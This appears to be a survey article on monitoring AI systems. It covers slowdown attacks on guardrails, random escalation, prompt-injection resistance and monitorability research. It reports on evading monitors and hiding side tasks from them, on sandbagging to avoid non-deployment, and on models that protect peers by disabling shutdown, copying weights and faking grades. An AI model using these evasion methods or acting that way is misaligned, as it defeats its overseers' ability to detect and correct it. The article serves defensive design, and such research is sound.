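Although a guardrail only has to judge the text, attacks designed for guardrails made them write 13 to 63 times as many tokens in *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The eight models tested included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and more capable models sometimes wrote even more. Six earlier slowdown attacks lengthened guardrails' output by at most 20%. In complete agent systems, the new attacks caused a peak delay 18 to 148 times the normal one, and a single tampered document could also hold up other agents that shared the guardrail.

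The effect on total response time depends on the monitor's usual share of it. If that share is f and the monitor takes A times as long as usual, the survey's formula gives a total time of 1 + f(A − 1) times the normal one. For example, if a monitor that normally takes 10% of the response time took 50 times as long, the whole response would take 5.9 times as long.

### Capping the budget safely

Detecting slowdown attacks is unreliable. The survey describes one attack that got past the detectors in its tests more than 98% of the time. A cap on computation doesn't require detection, but only a limit that software enforces while the model runs guarantees a maximum. Training or asking a model to be brief lowers average computation and may fail under attack.

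The operator still has to decide what happens when a check reaches its cap. Zhou and colleagues point out that letting the action through (failing open) gives attackers a way past the guardrail, while blocking it (failing closed) lets them shut out legitimate users. Failing closed can also weaken safety later. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of attacks that cause false alarms, warns that frustrated users may turn the safety system off.

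When the server in the GateDrain study refuses an image, the system keeps the small model's answer. That is reasonable for labelling photographs, but a monitor that did this would fail open on the inputs where its lightweight check had the lowest confidence.

A fallback between these two extremes is often better. A chatbot could send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with requests that its biology classifier flags. While a check runs, an agent could pause or take only actions that can't do lasting damage. If one mistake could be catastrophic, blocking is safer, even though it lets attackers disrupt the service.

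Separate limits for each account would stop one attacker from using up everyone's budget, but an attacker with many accounts could get around them. Gu and colleagues therefore also tested a combined limit on all unauthenticated users of the image cascade. It cut the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the server then refused 52% of the legitimate images that unauthenticated users' devices forwarded to it, up from 2.8%. Hong and colleagues suggest looking instead for users whose inputs need the full computation unusually often, which would at least direct the limits at the most likely attackers.

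### Keeping harmful inputs from looking easy

A cap on computation does not prevent false ease, where the attacker wants the system to compute less. Hong and colleagues showed that routing scores can fail in this direction too. In their tests, altered images often made early-exit networks stop sooner and give wrong answers.

The simplest defence is a minimum check that no score can switch off. The first stage of a cascade already checks everything, but the second stage also needs a minimum. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt could make the small reasoning model o1-mini think less, which made it easier to mislead. The larger o1-preview was much more resistant. The researchers point out that a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning. An operator could then repeat the check or use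 a different model.

A system can also read the monitored model's activations as well as its text, so an attacker has to disguise both. D²-Monitor's count of hesitation steps is one such signal. When the system reads the activations also matters. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied when an agent settles on following instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads. With thinking off, the outcome depended mostly on the model's state when it read the instructions. Turning thinking on lowered the share of the variation in outcomes already fixed at that point by 0.24 (uncertainty range 0.09 to 0.46).

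A monitor that scores the agent only once, when the agent reads the planted text, may therefore decide too early. The first part of the agent's reasoning isn't a reliable predictor either, because most runs that followed the instructions discussed them early, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. It would be safer to keep updating the score until the agent acts, much as Anthropic's probe does while Claude writes.

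Combining two signals helps most when they fail on different inputs, as Anthropic's probe and classifier seem to. But signals that make different mistakes on ordinary traffic may still fail together under attack. For example, researchers developed the guardrail attacks on a single open model, and the attacks carried over to eight models.

An operator should therefore measure how often the signals fail together on attacks, using attackers who know about the defence. The GateDrain study tested twelve ways of cleaning up images before the small model saw them. Once the attacker took these into account, the cascade again sent at least 99.8% of the altered images to the server.

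### Random escalation

The operator can also make the score matter less by sending some exchanges to the full check at random. Suppose the cascade escalates a random share q of all exchanges regardless of score, and the full check has recall r. If the score alone would escalate a share s of an attacker's harmful exchanges, the chance of catching any one of them is:

detection = r × (q + (1 − q) × s)

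An attacker who makes every harmful exchange look easy reduces s to 0, but detection can't fall below q × r. With q = 5% and r = 90%, the minimum is 4.5% per attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, the cascade then has a 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%, chance of catching at least one.

This guarantee holds only if the attacker can't predict which exchanges are selected and the first stage can't clear them. A system that averages the two stages' scores, as Anthropic's does, would violate the second condition, because a very confident "harmless" score from the probe could outweigh the classifier's score. For randomly selected exchanges, the system would have to use only the full check's verdict.

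The table shows the minimum detection rates for several values of q, assuming the reasoning monitor has 90% recall and uses twice as much compute as the monitored model, as in the first section's example.

| Share escalated at random | Added compute, relative to the monitored model | Catches a single attempt | Catches at least one of 20 | Catches at least one of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.45% | 9% | 59% |
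| 1% | 2% | 0.9% | 17% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 60% | over 99% |
| 20% | 40% | 18% | 98% | over 99% |

The attempts may not be independent, since an attacker is likely to reuse a prompt that works. Suppose the full check always catches 90% of attack methods and never catches the other 10%. At q = 5%, the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts with the same method is 58%, only slightly below the 60% for independent attempts. But this chance cannot exceed 90%, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

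If each attempt has a 4.5% chance of being caught, an attacker would get about 21 harmful answers on average before the first detection, and catching one attempt doesn't undo the others. Random escalation therefore works best against harm that takes many requests, or when the first detection lets the company ban the account or retrain the low-compute monitor. It gives little protection when a single answer could cause a disaster.

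It also finds very little when nobody is manipulating the score, because so few of the exchanges that pass the first monitor are harmful.

The theory behind random checks comes from inspection games. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced these in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify arms control agreements. They have since been applied to other problems, including tax audits and fare evasion. Never inspecting invites violations and always inspecting wastes effort on people who comply, so in equilibrium both sides choose at random. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models inspections that can miss a violation, so the chance of catching a violator is the probability of an inspection times the probability that it succeeds, which corresponds to q × r.

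By the same reasoning, if an attacker gains G from a successful attack and loses L when caught, random checks should deter the attacker once q × r exceeds G/(G + L). When q × r is 4.5%, the loss therefore has to be about 21 times the gain. The checks might deter an employee who could lose their job, but probably not someone who can open another free account in a minute.

*Audit Games* (2013) looks for an inspection policy that works even when the attacker knows it. Random escalation fits this well, because a company could publish the rate without revealing which exchanges it will select. Fixing the rate in advance also avoids a perverse result of the usual equilibrium, in which a larger penalty leads the inspector to inspect less and doesn't reduce violations (*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, 2026).

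### Whether more reasoning makes a model harder to mislead

The minimum of q × r is of little use if the attacker can also mislead the full check. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps. In one set of tests, they gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems and told them to ignore a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. As the models reasoned longer, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests where web pages contained planted instructions.

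Human testers also found it harder to mislead o1-preview when it reasoned more. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts to get a rule-breaking response at the lowest of five effort levels, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the differences are uncertain.

More reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that could reword harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every effort level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to dual-use information, since answering the reworded request may not break the model's rules.

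Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in open models. When the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed, with Qwen3-8B staying at around 70%. Some of QwQ's gain may be due to reasoning models doing badly when cut off after 100 tokens.

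A monitor faces both clear rule violations and ambiguous cases. An instruction in the input to approve an action breaks a clear rule, so more reasoning should help the monitor resist it. Whether a chemistry question is dangerous can be ambiguous, and a clearer policy may help more there than a longer chain of thought.

The reasoning should also stay private. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests but counted an attack as successful if the unwanted text appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. By that measure, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer, because the text has more chances to appear in a longer chain.

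Reasoning doesn't always help, even against planted instructions. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that turning thinking on made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly every scenario. In a banking scenario, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. Wu and colleagues' prompts explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data, which may partly explain why their result differed. If so, a monitor's prompt should also tell it to ignore such instructions.

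Extra reasoning also did little against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that such images misled a version of o1 that reads images 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest effort shown. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already interpret the altered input reasonably well. In their tests, a model with 20 billion parameters gained little from longer reasoning at first, but much more after they trained its image encoder to resist such changes. A monitor that is easy to mislead may therefore need better training before extra reasoning is worthwhile.

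Reasoning for longer on average is also different from getting stuck on one input. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. This is another reason to pass an exchange on when a monitor's reasoning is unusually long.

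## Measurements of monitor compute against model strength

The right amount of monitor compute also depends on the model the monitor watches. A stronger model may hide misbehaviour better, so catching as much of it may require a monitor with more compute, more information or a better underlying model. Since 2025, several groups have measured parts of this relationship.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

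The broadest set of measurements comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), which describes 13 evaluations of how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons in French, for example, even honest reasoning won't help a monitor that can't process French.

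The evaluations are of three types:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something in the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that this affected the model's behaviour. In one case, they told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and its chain of thought discussed choosing a wrong answer on purpose.
- **Process:** The model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions. If it gets the right answer, the monitor has to find evidence of one of them, such as the use of a particular theorem.
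- **Outcome-property:** The output itself reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the code passes every test, the model must have subverted the tests.

Many of the evaluations involve no misbehaviour. OpenAI included these because well-aligned models may misbehave too rarely to measure, but says it is an open question how well such evaluations predict real failures.

The score is recall multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of negative cases the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Unlike F1, this score doesn't change when the behaviour becomes rarer, so it allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates.

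However, the score barely reflects the differences in false positive rate that matter most in deployment. A monitor with 90% recall scores 0.891 at a 1% false positive rate and 0.900 at 0.01%, although the first rate produces 100 times as many false alarms.

### What extra monitor effort buys

To measure the effect of monitor compute, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had many different monitors judge the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and varied each monitor's reasoning effort. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors. More reasoning effort often helped too, even when a weak monitor judged a strong model.

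The benefit of more reasoning effort depended on what the monitor could read. Monitors saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. When the small model o4-mini could read the chain of thought, its score was higher and rose faster with effort. This is probably because a long chain of thought contains clues that a hasty reader will miss, whereas a short list of actions may contain no more clues after the first reading.

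These results seem to conflict with the Apple study, where reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in every safety comparison. But the two studies used different tasks and measures. Most of Apple's monitors judged short texts, while OpenAI's could read another model's reasoning. If a monitor's recall rises by 10 percentage points and its false positive rate by 2, it scores better on OpenAI's measure but would be worse for an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1%. OpenAI says its monitors often had true negative rates close to 1, which could mean 99% or 99.99%.

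OpenAI also raised the effort on every input at once. The results therefore show the average benefit of more effort, and an operator who gave more effort only to difficult inputs could see a larger or smaller benefit for the same compute.

### A smaller model that thinks for longer

Operators can also make the monitored model easier to monitor. OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared models with similar scores in science, mathematics and programming.

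A small model at high effort could almost match a larger model at low effort, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Switching to the smaller model requires more computation and may slightly reduce capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Switching from a large model to a small one that writes more tokens can also increase the monitor's compute. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of compute per token and writes 500 tokens, while the small one uses 2 units per token and writes 5,000. The small model then uses 10,000 units, twice as many as the large one. If the monitor uses 2 units for each token it reads, its compute rises from 1,000 units to 10,000, and the total rises from 6,000 to 20,000. A cascade would reduce the monitor's compute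 by sending it only some of the chains of thought.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests also resembled the models' training tasks, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. A user would also have to wait longer for an answer.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model, is about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model even though it writes shorter chains of thought, so length isn't the only thing that makes reasoning readable. The comparison has no results for the outcome-property type because the model never misbehaved on the one public dataset.

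The relationship between length and monitorability can also differ between models. In December 2025, OpenAI found that two large reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability. But the GPT-6 Astra model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so matching Sol's output length would usually not close the gap.

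A third option is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it just did. OpenAI asked, for example, whether the model had meaningfully used a hint, then gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time. Showing the monitor only the model's reply helped less, because the reasoning revealed more than the answers. The results are preliminary, but the method suits a cascade because the operator can limit the questions to exchanges that a first check escalates.

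### How oversight changes with the capability gap

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how monitoring changes as agents and monitors get stronger. It gave agents a software task along with a secret side task, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing a package with a known security hole. Other models, acting as monitors, then read the record of each run and estimated the probability that the agent had done something it wasn't assigned. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs were flagged.

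METR measured strength by time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer horizons completed more of them undetected. When monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent succeeded undetected. If this pattern holds, that rate should stay about the same as long as the monitors' horizons grow at the same proportional rate as the agents'.

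On average, monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

In many misses, the monitor detected the relevant action but misjudged it. For example, GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a vulnerability scanner but treated this as possibly part of the assigned task. Claude Code's auto mode made a similar mistake when it identified dangerous actions but gave reasons to allow them.

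METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and most agents made little effort to hide what they were doing. When a record was too long for a monitor to read, METR counted it as if the monitor had passed it. This happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest monitor, and less than 4% for most others, so GPT-3.5 Turbo looks worse than it would on judgment alone.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to express the effect of the capability gap as a formula. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to deceive it or escape. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles, based on the Elo system from chess:

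probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H and G are the players' ratings in that game. Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model gives better answers. The slope of the fitted line is the number of rating points a model gains in a game for each point of general ability.

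| Game | What the Guard has to do | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Guard |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard (debaters hardly improved) |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw planted in a program | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guard |

If the slopes differ, the odds of winning change even when both sides improve equally in general ability. Suppose the Guard gains 1 game point per general point and the Houdini gains 1.5. If they start level and each gains 200 general points, the Houdini moves 100 game points ahead, and the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%. With the slopes reversed, the Guard's chance would rise to 64%.

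The slope in Backdoor Code mostly reflects whether the Houdini could write a working backdoor at all, because the Guard won by default when it couldn't. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. For an operator who cares about recall on actual attacks, the slope is therefore less worrying than it first looks.

Engels and colleagues also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then helps oversee a stronger one still. Suppose a Guard would have a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each side's game score rises by one point for every point of general ability. Against a Houdini 400 general points stronger, the Guard wins 50% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps gives a 76% chance of success at each step, or 58% for both. Three steps give only 56%,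 because every extra step is another chance to fail.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* estimates that, in the actual games, oversight with the best number of steps would succeed between 9.4% (Wargames) and 51.7% (Debate) of the time against a model 400 points stronger. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The researchers' summary, which has the same title, says success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

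Those figures are extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. The models are all old, and the researchers told them to deceive instead of training them to. The experiments varied which model played the Guard but not how long it reasoned, so they don't show how much compute would make up for a given gap.

### An illustrative compute budget

None of these studies measured both how much recall extra compute buys and how much each new generation of models takes away. **The following model uses invented numbers** to show how the two interact. Suppose every tenfold increase in monitor compute adds 5 points of recall at a fixed false positive rate, and every new generation of monitored model costs 10 points. After n generations, with K times the original compute:

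recall = starting recall + 5 × log₁₀K − 10 × n

To keep recall constant after n generations, the monitor needs K = 100ⁿ times the compute, because log₁₀K has to equal 2n. That is 100 times the compute after one generation and 10,000 times after two. More generally, compute has to grow each generation by a factor of 10^(L/G), where L is the number of recall points lost per generation and G is the number gained per tenfold increase in compute.

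| Recall lost per generation | Recall gained per tenfold compute | Compute multiplier per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 10 |
| 10 points | 10 points | 10 |
| 10 points | 5 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 2 points | 100,000 |

A steeper gain from compute therefore greatly reduces the amount of compute needed. If access to the chain of thought doubled the gain from 5 points to 10, the compute multiplier would fall from 100 to 10.

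Selective escalation gives a large but one-time saving in compute. Running the reasoning monitor on 1% of exchanges instead of all of them cuts its compute by a factor of 100, which offsets the increase from one generation in the original example. For the next generation, the operator would have to escalate only 0.01% of exchanges or find another solution.

One solution is a stronger monitor. Suppose a newer model restores all 10 lost points at the same reasoning effort. Recovering them by having the old model reason more would multiply its cost by 100, so the newer model is cheaper if it costs less than 100 times as much per check. If it restored only 2 points, it would have to cost less than 2.5 times as much. A model that costs three times as much would therefore be much cheaper than extra reasoning in the first case but slightly more expensive in the second.

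The straight-line relationship can't hold for long. Recall can't exceed 100%, and the experiments on overthinking suggest that a monitor may stop improving, or get worse, well before its reasoning is 10,000 times as long. The loss per generation also varies. By the Elo formula, if a Guard starts 400 points ahead and loses 100 points at a time, its win rate falls by 6 percentage points, then 9, 12 and 14. In a game like Debate, where the overseen models hardly improved, the loss might be close to zero.

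Giving a monitor better information can improve detection more than increasing its reasoning effort or using a stronger model. METR's monitors caught GPT-5's side tasks at a rate 28 percentage points higher when they could read its reasoning. At 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would require about 400,000 times as much compute.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on its instructions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on cases that a 20-line program could decide correctly every time from the same information. The models averaged 39 points below a perfect score, not far above chance. The paper found no link between a model's capability and the size of its shortfall, although a sample of nine could reveal only a strong link. When seven of the models were told what to compare, their average accuracy rose from 59% to 84%.

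Operators can also train a monitor instead of buying the strongest model. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports that a trained version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, detected scheming better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models that had only been given instructions. An operator could run such a monitor on far more traffic for the same money, though it would need testing against each new generation of agents.

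### Which model should do the monitoring

OpenAI used the strongest model available to monitor its internal coding agents, which is the obvious choice if stronger monitors catch more. When the company described this system in March 2026, critics objected that a scheming model might not report copies of itself.

The OpenAI researcher who presented the work agreed that collusion is a concern that the company needs to measure. But he argued that the most powerful models are the best main monitors for now, with other monitors, including older models, checking the same sessions. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came from agents that were overly focused on finishing a task or appearing to finish it, and a monitor has no obvious reason to help hide that.

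Adding older models isn't necessarily cheap. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some cost more per token than their successors. Small versions of the newest model would be cheaper, but if they were trained on its outputs, they might share its faults.

Some experimental evidence supports the critics. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models it tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to. They introduced errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes and copied model weights elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), some models assigned to grade a peer pretended to do so accurately when they thought people were watching, then altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

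These models had read about their past interactions with the peer, and they protected cooperative peers more. A monitor doesn't normally need this history, so an operator can remove it from the record, along with the agent's name. Removing them may not be enough if the monitor can recognise another copy of itself from its writing.

A model can also judge its own actions leniently without intending to collude. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated the safety or correctness of actions. They often rated the same action more favorably in the conversation where they had taken it than in a new conversation. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

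The bias also made models worse at telling good code from bad. When models rated code in a new conversation, their AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when they rated their own code in the next turn and to 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same response. Larger reasoning budgets didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't by itself cause the bias, which seems to come from the structure of the conversation.

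This suggests monitoring in a fresh conversation, even if the monitor is the same model as the agent. The monitor then has to process the record again, but that is usually a better use of compute than asking the agent to think harder about its own behaviour. OpenAI's follow-up questions partly avoid the problem because a separate monitor reads the agent's reasoning and makes the judgment.

Operators also need to test a monitor on the actions of the model it will watch. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when models rated the actions of another model or a person. A test set built from such actions could make self-monitoring look much safer than it is.

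A rough calculation shows why the OpenAI researcher's combination makes sense. Suppose the newest model has 90% recall when it reports honestly and 0% when it colludes, while an older model always has 60%. If the operator can use only one, the newest catches more on average as long as the chance of collusion is below one in three. Using both and accepting a flag from either gives 96% recall if the newest is honest and their mistakes are independent, and still gives 60% if it colludes. However, the operator has to run a second monitor and handle its false alarms.

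Outsiders can't yet tell how well the companies' combinations work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass through later filters to a human reviewer. To test directly for collusion, researchers could plant the same misbehaviour in records from the monitor's own model and from other models, then compare how much from each source reaches a human reviewer.
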